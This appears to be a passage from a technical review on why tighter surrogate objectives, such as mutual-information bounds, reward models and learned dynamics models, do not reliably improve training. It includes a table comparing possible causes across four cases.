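A second test comes from representation learning, where a network called an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, or code, meant to be useful for later tasks. One approach encodes two parts of an image and maximises the mutual information between their codes, which measures how much one code reveals about the other. Mutual information is hard to compute, so training uses a lower bound instead. This bound depends on another network, the critic, which scores how well two codes match. A more flexible critic allows a tighter bound.

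Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, trained encoders on the top and bottom halves of MNIST digits. They judged each encoder by how well a linear classifier could recognise the digit from the code of the top half. With one of the two bounds they tested, the most flexible critic gave the tightest bound, but classification from its codes was barely more accurate than from the raw pixels (about 85%). A simple bilinear critic gave a looser bound and better codes. They compare this result with Rainforth and colleagues' finding that looser bounds can produce better inference networks.

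One of their experiments supports a closer comparison than they draw. If both encoders are invertible, no information is lost, so the mutual information is constant in the encoder parameters, just as $\log p_\theta(x)$ is constant in $\phi$. Yet the bounds rose during training and the codes became more useful, so the entire training signal came from the gap between the bound and the mutual information.

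The inference network's purpose is to close that gap, but closing it does not guarantee a useful code. Tschannen and colleagues trained an invertible encoder to be useless to a linear classifier. The classifier did worse on its codes than on raw pixels, even though their mutual information was as high as possible. A lossless image compressor such as PNG would also score perfectly on mutual information, and its output would probably be hard for a linear classifier to use.

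A perfect optimiser would not help, because maximising mutual information is not the same as finding a useful code. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the target is wrong, whereas in certified training the optimisation fails. Tschannen and colleagues trained two kinds of encoder to the same bound value, and the convolutional one produced clearly better codes. Much of the success came from the architecture, which the tightness of the bound does not measure.

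### What a general explanation can predict

The table sets the possible causes against all four cases.

| Possible cause | Inference network at large $K$ | Accurate but flat reward model | Tight relaxation | Tight mutual-information bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient shrinks as the surrogate improves | Yes, once $K$ is large enough | Only for some ground-truth rewards | Not the main problem | Exact target is flat if encoders are invertible |
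| Noise outweighs the gradient | With standard estimators | Depends on the source of the noise | Not the main problem | Not tested |
| Jumps, traps or plateaus | Not needed to explain the result | Policy can stall on mediocre outputs | Yes | Not tested |
| Target differs from the real goal | No | Not if the rewards rank outputs correctly | No | Yes |
| Likely remedy | Estimator with less noise | Larger reward gaps or learning rate | Smoother loss | Better-suited objective or architecture |

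No row has a plain "yes" in every column. The only statement true of all four is that a better score on the usual measure did not guarantee better training. This is too general to predict when a tighter surrogate will be worse or by how much, or to show how to repair it.

The same pattern occurs even when training uses no gradient of the surrogate. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its environment and plans with the model's predictions. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared 1,000 models for balancing a pole and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. On data covering the full range of states, it found no clear relationship between a model's accuracy and the reward the agent earned. The planner, PETS, chooses actions by sampling candidate sequences, so poor gradients can't be the reason. *A Unified View on Solving Objective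 Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues, traces the problem to a mismatch between predicting well and acting well. *Evaluating Useful Surrogate Models for Configuration Tuning Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that accuracy is also a misleading guide to choosing models for tuning software settings.

Razin and colleagues note that stronger language models do not always produce better training data for a smaller model. They treat this finding as similar to their own but distinct. In the work on training data that they discuss, the stronger model provides weak supervision, whereas an accurate reward model can provide excellent supervision if it separates the policy's outputs well enough.

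The best reason to distinguish the causes is that a remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another. Smoothing would not restore a gradient to an objective that is already flat. A larger learning rate can rescue training when rewards are uniformly small, but it would only magnify the noise in the inference network's standard gradient estimate.
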